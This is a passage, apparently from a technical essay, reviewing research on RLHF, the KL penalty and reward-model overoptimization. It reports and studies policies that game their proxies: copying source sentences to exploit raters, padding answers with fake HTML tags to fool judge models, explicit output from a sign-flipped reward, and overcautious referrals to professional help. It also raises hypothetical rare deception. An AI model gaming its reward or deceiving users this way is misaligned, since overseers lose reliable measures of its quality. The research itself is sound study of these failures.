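The instructions to raters confirm this. For the cheerful task, raters had to pick the most positive and happy continuation, considering the moods of the characters and the narrator. For the descriptive task, they judged the quantity and vividness of physical details. Neither set of instructions mentions grammar or whether the continuation fits the story. Raters would probably have rejected incoherent text, but they rarely if ever saw any, because the candidates came from GPT-2 or from a policy that the penalty kept close to it. Their choices therefore gave the reward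 model little evidence that a text should be in English.

The experimenters deliberately left coherence out of the reward and relied on GPT-2 to supply it, so coherence disappeared along with the penalty. The gibberish is therefore less surprising, and while it clearly shows that the pretrained model contributed fluency that the feedback did not, it is weaker evidence about good behaviour.

On the summarization tasks, the instructions asked for summaries that were accurate and made sense, and the KL penalty was applied throughout. The policies trained on 60,000 labels still learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters preferred their summaries to the human-written ones in 96% of Reddit cases and 84% of news cases. Ziegler and colleagues thought that some raters were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy,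 so the policies were exploiting a habit the researchers had not noticed.

The starting model made a large difference. When the same kind of training began from a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries, whole-sentence copying fell to 6% on Reddit posts and 30% on news. These summaries looked more like a person's work, but they were less truthful. Of 30 Reddit summaries checked from each policy, 26 were accurate for the copier, 11 for the policy that started with supervised fine-tuning, and 8 for the fine-tuned starting model. The starting model's tendency to paraphrase badly largely survived reinforcement learning, which one would also expect if training keeps a policy near its start.

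### The flipped sign

A bug in the same project showed more clearly than any of the planned runs that a model can write fluently and still behave badly. While reorganizing their code, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. They write that such an error would normally produce gibberish, but this one also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the policy optimized for negative sentiment while still writing natural language. Their brief account makes sense if one flip applied to the whole penalized reward and the other to the penalty inside it. The two flips would then cancel for the penalty, which would keep pulling the policy toward natural language.

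The instructions had told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep while it trained and found out only after it had finished. They describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output", and suggest giving raters a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line.

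The penalty did not help because, as with the one-in-a-million reply in the first section, a policy can switch to something its reference model rarely writes and add only a few nats of KL divergence. If the reference model would turn a passage explicit once in ten thousand tries, always doing so adds 9.2 nats. At a β of 0.1 that is a penalty of 0.9 points, compared with 16.6 points for the nonsense string. The penalty is large for text that is unlikely word by word and small for fluent text on an unlikely subject, which includes bad conduct in good English.

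This supports one part of the pretraining-prior explanation, that RLHF selects among things the starting model could already write. But selection works just as well when the criterion is bad, so that guarantees little about the result. A defender of the explanation would answer, fairly, that no one expects a good prior to survive a reward for the worst possible output. Still, closeness to human text did not by itself make this policy well behaved, because human text contains plenty of what the raters disliked. The evidence is a single accident, and Ziegler and colleagues give no figures for the run's drift or reward.

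### Summaries that drifted too far

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3-style models with 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The reference model was an SFT model trained on summaries that the posts' own authors had written. They varied β to get policies at different distances from this model, training each against an early version of their reward model. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

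Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. When optimized against this reward model, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy drifted 3.8 nats at a β of 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07 and 19 at 0.05. Halving β multiplied drift by five, slightly more than the factor of four that the bell-curve calculation in the previous section would give.

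The most extreme policy for which Stiennon and colleagues print samples had drifted about 250 nats from the SFT model. Over a 48-token summary, that makes a typical token roughly 180 times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model. For a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" It continued with a complaint about fitness progress, some swearing and a plea for help. Summaries of other posts followed nearly the same template, describing a landlord, a roommate and a girlfriend as behaving "stubbornly". The paper notes that the summaries, though long and poor, still reflect the rough gist of each post.

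This failure differs from the one in the review-classifier run because the reward was supposed to cover good English. Stiennon and colleagues had told raters to consider clarity as well as accuracy. But the reward model had learned to score clarity on summaries that were already readable, so its scores were unreliable on text like this. Like Ziegler and colleagues, they use the penalty to deter collapse onto a single kind of output and to keep outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, but they no longer need it to define the task.

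Smaller errors in the reward model may explain why the template took the form it did. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the human-written summary higher about two times in three when "What should I do?" was added to it. The extreme policy, trained against an earlier reward model of the same size, ended nearly all its printed summaries by begging for help. Reward models also tended to favor longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by making it shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred the improved version 63% of the time, against 76% for humans. Errors like these do little damage when the policy stays close to the SFT model, because few summaries differ enough for the errors to decide the ranking. At 250 nats, they may have shaped most of what the policy wrote.

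How much drift is too much also seems to depend on the feedback. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy drifted 18 nats, and raters preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Stiennon and colleagues had trained the final reward model partly on more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from the policies that had drifted 9.4 and 19 nats, so its training data included human judgements of the kind of text that a drifting policy writes. They had also cleaned the data and improved the training settings in the meantime, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, it suggests that people can extend the range in which a reward model is reliable by rating text from policies that have drifted further, which would favour the feedback explanation.

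### Incoherence and misbehaviour

The gibberish shows that a reward model can give excellent scores to text unlike anything it was trained on. This is evidence more about the reward model than about the policy's dispositions. A policy that answers every prompt with the same string of adverbs can no longer do anything useful, deceive a rater, or work around an instruction. Christiano's deeper worry was about a capable system that earns high ratings by means its raters would reject if they understood them. Observing this requires a policy that stays competent as it drifts from the pretrained model and then acts against what people want.

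None of these early runs shows whether loosening the penalty makes a capable model less cooperative. The sign-flipped policy stayed fluent, but it did what its inverted reward specified. The copying policies came closer to showing this because they were competent and exploited their raters, but what they did was mild and happened with the penalty in place.

Drift from the pretrained model may not always be as easy to notice as it was in these experiments, where a developer could read a few samples, see nonsense and stop the run. The policies wrote nonsense because it earned a high reward. When nonsense earns nothing, as when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, training doesn't favour it, and a policy might drift a long way while remaining competent. These experiments were unlikely to produce such a policy because gibberish could earn a high reward in them.

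## How true quality changes with distance from the starting model

Human ratings are expensive, so early experimenters could check only a few drifted policies against people's real preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters, which let them measure answer quality at many distances from the SFT model. Quality rose at first, levelled off, and then fell gradually as the policies drifted further. Runs with and without a KL penalty followed the same curve, which suggests that the penalty improved quality no more than stopping early would have.

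### A reward model in place of people

The gold reward in these experiments was the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the reply with the higher gold score in each pair as the better one. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored its replies with the gold model, which takes very little compute per reply.

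The policy started as a GPT-3 model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, that had been fine-tuned on InstructGPT's example answers. Gao and colleagues measured drift from this supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. They shifted the scores so that the SFT model's average was zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one, so a gold reward of 1 means the policy's average reply scores one standard deviation above the SFT model's.

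They optimized with PPO, setting β to zero in all but one set of runs. They also used best-of-n, which draws n replies from the unchanged starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

### The two laws

Let d be the square root of the drift in nats. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold reward well, where a and b are constants fitted to the data:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

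The constants differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both formulas, *a* sets how fast quality climbs and *b* sets how strongly the curve bends back down. While the gold reward fell, the proxy reward kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to *d*.

To find the peak of the reinforcement learning curve, set its slope to zero. The slope is a − b ln d − b, which is zero at

$$d=\exp\!\Big(\frac{a}{b}-1\Big)$$

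and the gold reward there is b times d. The slope of the best-of-n curve is a − 2bd, so its peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b).

The constants in these two examples are invented to show the scale. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the reinforcement learning peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which is a drift of about 20 nats. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which requires picking the best of about 1,400 replies. The table applies the reinforcement learning law at increasing distances, with a second column for a slightly smaller b.

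| Drift (nats) | Gold reward, a = 1, b = 0.4 | Gold reward, a = 1, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 80 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 150 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

In the middle column, the policy's true quality stays within 8% of its best between 10 and 40 nats from the starting model. Beyond 40 nats, quality falls faster, and at about 150 nats the policy is no better than the starting model.

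Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept those that fit. They chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right close to the starting model, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues kept it because versions with a finite slope predicted the curve less well at larger drifts.

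### Better feedback moves the peak

The second column of the table imitates the larger proxies that Gao and colleagues trained. Under reinforcement learning, they could use the same a for every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The peak's position depends on the exponential of a/b, so lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves it from 20 nats to 106.

More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, but collecting four times as many helped. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that combining several reward models with a small KL penalty kept quality close to its best through 10,000 steps of PPO.

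All the policies in the proxy-size experiment started from the same SFT model, but at the same drift from it, their quality depended on how good the proxy was. This matters for the pretraining-prior explanation because closeness to the starting model can't fully explain RLHF's success if a drift of 80 nats is harmful with one reward model and fine with another.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of data more exactly. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the range, so 500 times as much feedback gives a modest improvement. The logarithm without the square root fits nearly as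 well (it explains 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, against 99.2%), so the exact form is less certain than the fact that growth is slow. They selected or reweighted replies sampled from a fixed model, as an ideal optimizer would, and did not train any policies.

### Why the square root of KL

The practice of plotting reward against the square root of drift comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). These Anthropic researchers trained assistants of up to 52 billion parameters and noticed that, for much of the training, the proxy reward rose nearly linearly with the square root of drift. Korbak and colleagues left this relationship unexplained.

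Bai and colleagues explain that, for small changes, reward should grow with the square root of KL. If a model praises a bad business plan 10% of the time, raising that to 11% gives a KL divergence of about 0.0005 nats. Raising it to 12% gives about 0.0021, roughly four times as much, while the gain in reward from praise only doubles. KL grows with the square of a small change and reward grows in proportion to the change, which gives the square-root relationship. This holds as long as the starting model isn't already at a maximum of the reward, and there is no reason it would be, since nobody had trained it on that reward.

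Bai and colleagues concluded that most of RLHF training stays in this small-change regime. They suggested that where the line is straight, RLHF may only be concentrating the model on a subset of its existing behaviours, and that where the line bends, the model may be learning something new. This is close to the pretraining-prior explanation. But a policy also changes only a little when training has pushed it only a little, so the straight line fits the weak-optimization explanation equally well.

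Their own KL penalty had very little effect. They set β to 0.001, and drift usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1. They write that it "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

Bai and colleagues guessed that the straight line might be an upper limit on how much reward a policy can gain at a given drift. Aouad and colleagues prove such a limit for a simplified model in which gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a drift of K nats and any positive number t, a standard inequality gives

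$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\,\sigma^2}{2}$$

Choosing t = √(2K)/σ minimizes the right-hand side, so the gain is at most σ√(2K). In the bell-curve calculation in the section on reweighting, a drift of 1/(2β²) produced a gain of 1/β standard deviations, which is exactly this limit. The gain can reach the limit there because the reward being optimized is also the one being measured.

The same argument, applied to the negative of the reward, limits how far the average reward can fall. If rewards follow a bell curve, a policy that has drifted 0.1 nats from the starting model can be at most 0.45 standard deviations worse on average. This bound rules out a sharp drop near the start, so the smoothness of the curve there is little evidence about the model. At 10 nats the limit is 4.5 standard deviations in either direction, which leaves room for a sudden collapse. The gradual decline that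 Gao and colleagues saw at larger drifts is therefore a real finding.

### The penalty as early stopping

To test the effect of the penalty coefficient β, Gao and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies against a proxy of the same size, using several values of β, including zero. A stronger penalty made both drift and gold reward level off earlier in training, but the runs fall on one curve when gold reward is plotted against drift. A run that the penalty held at a given drift had about the same gold reward as an unpenalized run passing through that drift.

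A developer who watches the gold reward and stops in time gets answers as good as those of a developer who tuned β. This finding is consistent with the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got without a penalty, because an unpenalized policy keeps drifting until somebody stops it, and it gets worse once it passes the peak in gold reward.

At equal drift, the penalized policies had higher proxy rewards than the unpenalized ones but no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was wider. This may be because the exact penalized optimum, described in the section on reweighting, has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same drift, so training with a penalty should push a policy toward the most proxy reward per nat. The extra proxy reward apparently came from replies that the proxy overrated. Because of the wider gap, Gao and colleagues left the penalty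 out of all their other reinforcement learning runs.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that the penalized policies must have differed from the unpenalized ones, because the penalized policies earned more proxy reward. The two could therefore generalize differently even though their answers were equally good.

Gao and colleagues caution that the result may not hold under other settings, since they mostly used PPO's defaults and had seen some evidence that it "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". They also did not know why PPO's limit on the size of each update, which slows drift even when β is zero, seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty. Later researchers have run sweeps of β, which the next section covers.

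If the result holds, β is less useful as a test than it first seemed. Lowering β moves a run further along the same curve that longer training would follow, where distance from the starting model and the amount of optimization increase together.

### What a nat buys

Reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n does, both to reach peak true quality and to decline from it. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows roughly with the logarithm of n. PPO keeps sampling from a policy it has already changed, and without a KL penalty its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

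Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimized. Changes that have nothing to do with the reward can increase a policy's KL. A policy that learned to open every reply with a harmless phrase the SFT model uses once in a million replies would have drifted 13.8 nats and be no better or worse. A small, targeted change can matter much more. Suppose a policy behaves exactly like the SFT model except on one prompt in a thousand, where it always does something the SFT model would do once in ten thousand tries. Its KL divergence is 9.2 nats on those prompts but averages only 0.009 over all prompts, which is too small to separate the policy from the starting model on a plot against KL.

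When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between proxy and gold and then reached a higher peak gold reward. This similarity makes the proxy score a somewhat better measure of optimization across methods, but scores from different reward models can't be compared without recalibration.

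A rule such as "20 nats is safe" doesn't carry over from one experiment to another. Within a single method and with the same reward model, though, quality still changes very predictably with drift.

### Two ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues use a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant to ask which version of the law explains why their curves bend.

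In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the gold reward plus unrelated noise. Choosing the replies with the highest proxy scores selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both are bell-shaped with mean zero, a reply with proxy score c has an expected gold reward of

$$c\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the proxy's noise has half the variance of the gold reward, replies that score 3 on the proxy have an average gold reward of 2. A higher proxy score still means a better reply on average, so regressional Goodhart alone would make the gold curve rise more slowly than the proxy without ever falling.

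Since the measured curves do turn down, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy's replies move away from the ones the proxy was trained on and the patterns the proxy learned no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, even though extra length eventually adds nothing. The researchers had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. On this reading, the b term comes mainly from extremal errors, and regressional errors account for the difference between the slope of the proxy reward and a.

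Staying close to the SFT model can therefore prevent extremal errors but not regressional ones, which arise in choosing among perfectly ordinary replies.

The taxonomy also includes adversarial Goodhart, where the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see it, because their models were not capable enough. They warn that their laws may break down, possibly suddenly, once models are capable enough to do this.

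### Retraining the reward model along the way

If extremal errors come from replies the proxy has never seen, collecting fresh comparisons on the policy's new replies should help. Gao and colleagues work out how much their law predicts. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, that a and b stay the same from round to round, and that the distances add up. Each round then gains (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

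$$d\,(a-b\ln d+b\ln k)$$

which is b·d·ln k more than a single round over the same distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, covering d = 4.5 in one go gains about 1.8. Covering it in two rounds gains about 3.0, which is two rounds of 5 nats at 1.5 each.

The formula can't hold for large k, because it predicts that reward grows without limit as the steps get smaller and more numerous. This follows from the infinite slope at the origin, and Gao and colleagues say that the law must fail below some minimum distance, which they had not determined. Retraining also doesn't help with regressional errors, since every new proxy has its own noise.

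Bai and colleagues tested the robustness of their reward models by splitting their comparisons in half, training a reward model on each half, then optimizing policies against one model and scoring them with the other. The two models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used to train the policy gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust. The test probably understates how inflated the scores were, because both models learned from the same crowdworkers and may make the same mistakes. These results led Bai and colleagues to have crowdworkers compare their newest policies, add those comparisons to the training data, and train new reward models and policies about once a week. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models significantly higher.

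### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not train a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives the reward that any policy implies for each reply, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the reply's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. DPO trains the policy directly on people's comparisons so that this implied reward ranks the preferred replies higher. Because there is no separate reward model to exploit, one might expect the hump-shaped curve to disappear.

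*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts. The models were trained with DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β each. As a stand-in for the gold reward, the paper used how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose with drift and then fell. Many of the runs with a loose tie to the reference model did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse as drift grew. IPO drifted less at the same β and overoptimized less.

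Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning law fit these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fit about equally well. So the evidence that true quality rises and then falls as the square root of KL grows is much stronger than the evidence for any particular formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in the data. If people disagree about two replies, with one comparison favouring each, and a third possible reply appears in no comparison, a policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two fits the data as well as possible. So does a policy that almost always writes the third, provided it gives the other two equal probability. Real preference data covers a tiny fraction of possible replies, so such gaps are widespread. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved probability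 onto sequences that were absent from the data. The comparisons do not rule out such replies, so whether a policy produces them depends on the starting model and how training changes it.

### Does a better starting model allow more drift?

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. If the prior keeps RLHF on track, a stronger pretrained model might be expected to tolerate more drift before its answers get worse. The larger policy began with better answers and gained less from training, but the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy is a more accurate model of the human demonstrations, which would raise the starting point without changing the rest of the curve.

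They tried only two sizes, and other experiments gave conflicting results. In the Pythia runs, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further at the same β and began to decline almost immediately, while the largest held up better. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, saw something like the reverse. They trained policies to write stories, using smaller language models as judges and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes as the gold standard. With judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion one at about step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of a run of about 460 steps. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies did better throughout. The peaks are measured in training steps, not distance from the starting model, so the first pattern could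 arise because larger policies drift faster. The prior clearly affects how good a policy is at the start of RLHF, but it is still unclear whether it also widens the range over which RLHF keeps working.

### What the average leaves out

The hump is common, but an imperfect proxy does not always produce it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy with the same error for every reply. Such a proxy still ranks replies perfectly, so optimizing it does no harm. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviours that optimization favours.

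True quality can change erratically on a single prompt even when the average is smooth. Gao and colleagues report their best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the winner was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was a sentence about a tornado, at −0.34, and at n = 30,000 a definition of a pothole, at 0.55. The proxy score rose each time. The smooth curve appears only after averaging over many prompts, which would hide sudden changes that occur at different distances from the starting model. So the curves show that average quality declines smoothly, but they are compatible with abrupt changes in how a policy handles a particular kind of request.

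A policy can also score well on average and still fail in specific ways. Bai and colleagues found that many of their earlier policies gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question, such as telling users to seek professional help when they expressed the slightest displeasure. The policies had overoptimized for harmlessness, which is easy to achieve by refusing, and were probably still under-trained on helpfulness. In the story-writing experiments, Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories from one policy at the peak of its gold reward began with the same line.

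Gold reward measures the average quality of answers, which is different from whether a model is cooperative. If a policy deceived its users once in 10,000 replies, and each deception lowered quality by ten standard deviations, the average would fall by only 0.001 standard deviations. The policies here also had little opportunity for such behaviour, since they wrote single replies to single prompts and had no tools to misuse.

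The gold model is an imperfect stand-in for people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out the gap between what raters choose and what they want, for example when a rater picks an answer that only looks right. Their gold model was trained on the choices of raters who can make this mistake, so a policy that became good at producing answers that only look right could keep raising its gold score.

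## When a stronger penalty prevents reward hacking and when it does not

In experiments that used reward models as proxies, Gao and colleagues found the KL penalty no better than early stopping. Developers now also train policies against programs that check answers and language models that act as judges, and these proxies have different flaws. Whether the penalty helps depends heavily on the proxy and on what the reference model was already likely to write.

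### Three kinds of proxy reward

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models against all three kinds of proxy. They compared runs with a KL penalty, runs without one, and runs with their alternative, gradient regularization. They used a variant of GRPO, which samples several replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They put the penalty in the loss. Shah and colleagues showed that the usual way of doing this in GRPO does not exactly follow the gradient of the intended penalty.

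In the reward-model experiments, the policies answered general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the training comparisons and later judged whether each policy's replies beat reference replies. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best β between 0.03 and 0.15 at each model size, and stopped each run early based on its training win rate.

The mathematics experiments used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In one version, a program awarded up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 more for following the required format. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model replaced the program's check of the answer. Given the problem, the true solution and the policy's reply, it scored correctness from 1 to 5, and the experimenters rescaled that score to between 0 and 2 points. The penalized runs used a β of 0.05, carried over from the other experiments without tuning. The table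 gives win rates for the instruction task and true accuracy for mathematics.

| Proxy and policy size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Program, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
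| Program, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge model, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge model, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a program checked the answers, the penalty made no real difference to the larger policy and made the smaller one eight points worse. This fits with Ackermann and colleagues' observation that the developers of the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty, although those of Kimi K2 kept it. When a judge model graded the answers instead, the larger policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems unless something restrained it. In the unrestrained runs, the judge's scores rose sharply while the policy filled its replies with extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

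The penalty did much less for the smaller policy under the same judge. That policy gained 3.5 points, which is about the size of the variation between random seeds. The reweighting formula may explain why. When a correct answer and a string of tags that fools the judge both earn the top score, the optimal policy produces them in the same ratio as the reference model. The penalty should therefore prevent reward hacking better when the reference model is often right than when it is seldom right. This explanation is only a guess, because the larger policy's figures appear to come from one run and the smaller model's 3% may partly reflect failure to use the answer format.

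Rule-based rewards also produced a milder problem. Without regularization, the smaller policy earned nearly all the formatting points, but its accuracy suffered. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, an unregularized 1.5-billion-parameter policy improved at every difficulty level for 250 steps. Over the next 750, its accuracy fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest questions and rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest. Ackermann and colleagues call this reward hacking. The term seems a stretch, since the policy earns its points with correct answers and the changes are small.

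### Regularizing the gradient

Gradient regularization, which does not limit drift, subtracts from the objective a multiple of the squared length of the reward gradient, the vector that gives the rate at which the expected reward changes with each of the model's weights. When the gradient is long, a tiny change to the weights can change the reward a lot. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights very slightly along it, computes it again, and uses the difference to steer training toward weights where the gradient is shorter.

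The method assumes that proxy errors are often narrow. A particular arrangement of tags might fool a judge when a slightly different one would not, whereas nearly identical replies usually have similar true quality. If so, a policy whose reward is very sensitive to small changes is probably exploiting an error. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this for policies that choose points in a continuous space, though language models do not work this way. In the judge experiments, the gradient grew larger as the cheating began.

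They acknowledge that the method does not protect against a proxy that is wrong over a broad region. A reward model that scored all forms of flattery highly would have this flaw, so these results provide little evidence about sycophancy.

Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in every row of the table without referring to the starting model. That counts against the view that answers stay good only because the policy is held close to its start, but it doesn't refute it. The comparison measured answer quality, not drift, and the regularized policies may have stayed fairly close anyway. The advantage also depended on the reward model. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction experiment with three different reward models, gradient regularization had its largest lead with the weaker ones. With the most accurate one, a method that keeps the KL penalty but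 moves the reference model did slightly better, at 42.4% against 40.2%.

### Resetting the reference model

A reference reset replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy at intervals during training. Ackermann and colleagues took the idea from a 2025 paper on reasoning models by Liu and colleagues, and reset the reference every 200 steps while training models to summarize Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter reward model labelled the training comparisons and served as the gold standard. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, higher than a Pythia model nearly three times its size reached with an ordinary penalty. Two of the other three models gained 8 and 16 points, and the largest Qwen model stayed about the same.

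On paper, resets should be equivalent to a smaller β. Each round multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by exp(r/β), so after k rounds of perfect training the policy is

$$\pi_k(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{1}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{k\,r(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where π₁ is the starting model. This is the optimum for a fixed reference and a penalty strength of β/k. In the earlier three-reply example, four rounds at β = 4 would end at the policy for β = 1, which writes junk 48% of the time.

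Ackermann and colleagues tested the equivalence in several ways. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they tried six fixed values of β from 0.03 to 0.08, and none matched the runs with resets on a plot of gold reward against drift from the starting model. They also kept the original reference and lowered β to β/2 in the second round, β/3 in the third and so on. This beat a constant β but fell short of resets. Finally, they compared a run at β = 0.06 with a run that used resets at β = 0.3. The two runs had similar proxy rewards at about the point the formula predicts, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

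The formula describes where perfect training ends, but real training stops earlier and follows a particular path. Within each round, the proxy reward rose quickly and then levelled off. The gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own summaries only after that. The next round then started from a region where the proxy was more reliable. Longer rounds helped until they required too much compute. A strong KL penalty toward the previous round's policy also preserves that round's gains, whereas a weak penalty toward the original model does not.

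Liu and colleagues had a different reason for resets, which was that the penalty grows until it outweighs the reward and learning stalls. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which trains reasoning models in unusually long runs, gives the same reason. If that were the whole explanation, a smaller β should have worked as well as resets, but for summarization it did not. Stalling may still matter in very long runs.

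β is a poor control for closeness to the pretrained model, because lowering it allows more drift and also weakens whatever steadying effect the penalty has on training. If quality falls in an experiment that lowers β, the cause could be less stable training and have little to do with human text. Resetting the reference model to a recent copy of the policy separates the two effects, since the policy can then move far from the pretrained model while a strong penalty keeps it close to its recent self.

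Some work on reasoning uses the penalty only to keep training stable. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for shorter reasoning, and warns that a policy that changes too fast learns to stop early and loses its ability to reason. To prevent this, it penalizes divergence from a regularly updated reference, which limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually moves. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training on spatial questions about videos and images easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a β as small as 0.0001 prevented it. At that strength, even 100 nats of divergence would lower the reward by only 0.01 points, so the penalty can hardly have worked by discouraging policies far from the reference. The paper suggests that the effect may be specific to this kind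 of problem.

### Errors that a tiny divergence can exploit

The penalty can also fail because of how large the proxy's errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. It defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. A bell curve is light-tailed because its extreme values become rare very quickly.

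Suppose that errors are independent of quality and that, under the reference model, the chance of an error above x points is 1/x³, a heavy-tailed distribution. An error above 10,000 points then occurs once in a trillion replies. Consider a policy that matches the reference model except that one reply in 100 has an error above 10,000 points. Those replies have an average error of 15,000 points, so the policy's average proxy reward rises by 150. Its KL divergence is 0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻¹²) + 0.99 × ln(0.99), or about 0.22 nats. The table shows what happens when the policy produces large errors less often but makes them larger.

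| Error size (points) | How often the policy does it | Gain in proxy reward | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
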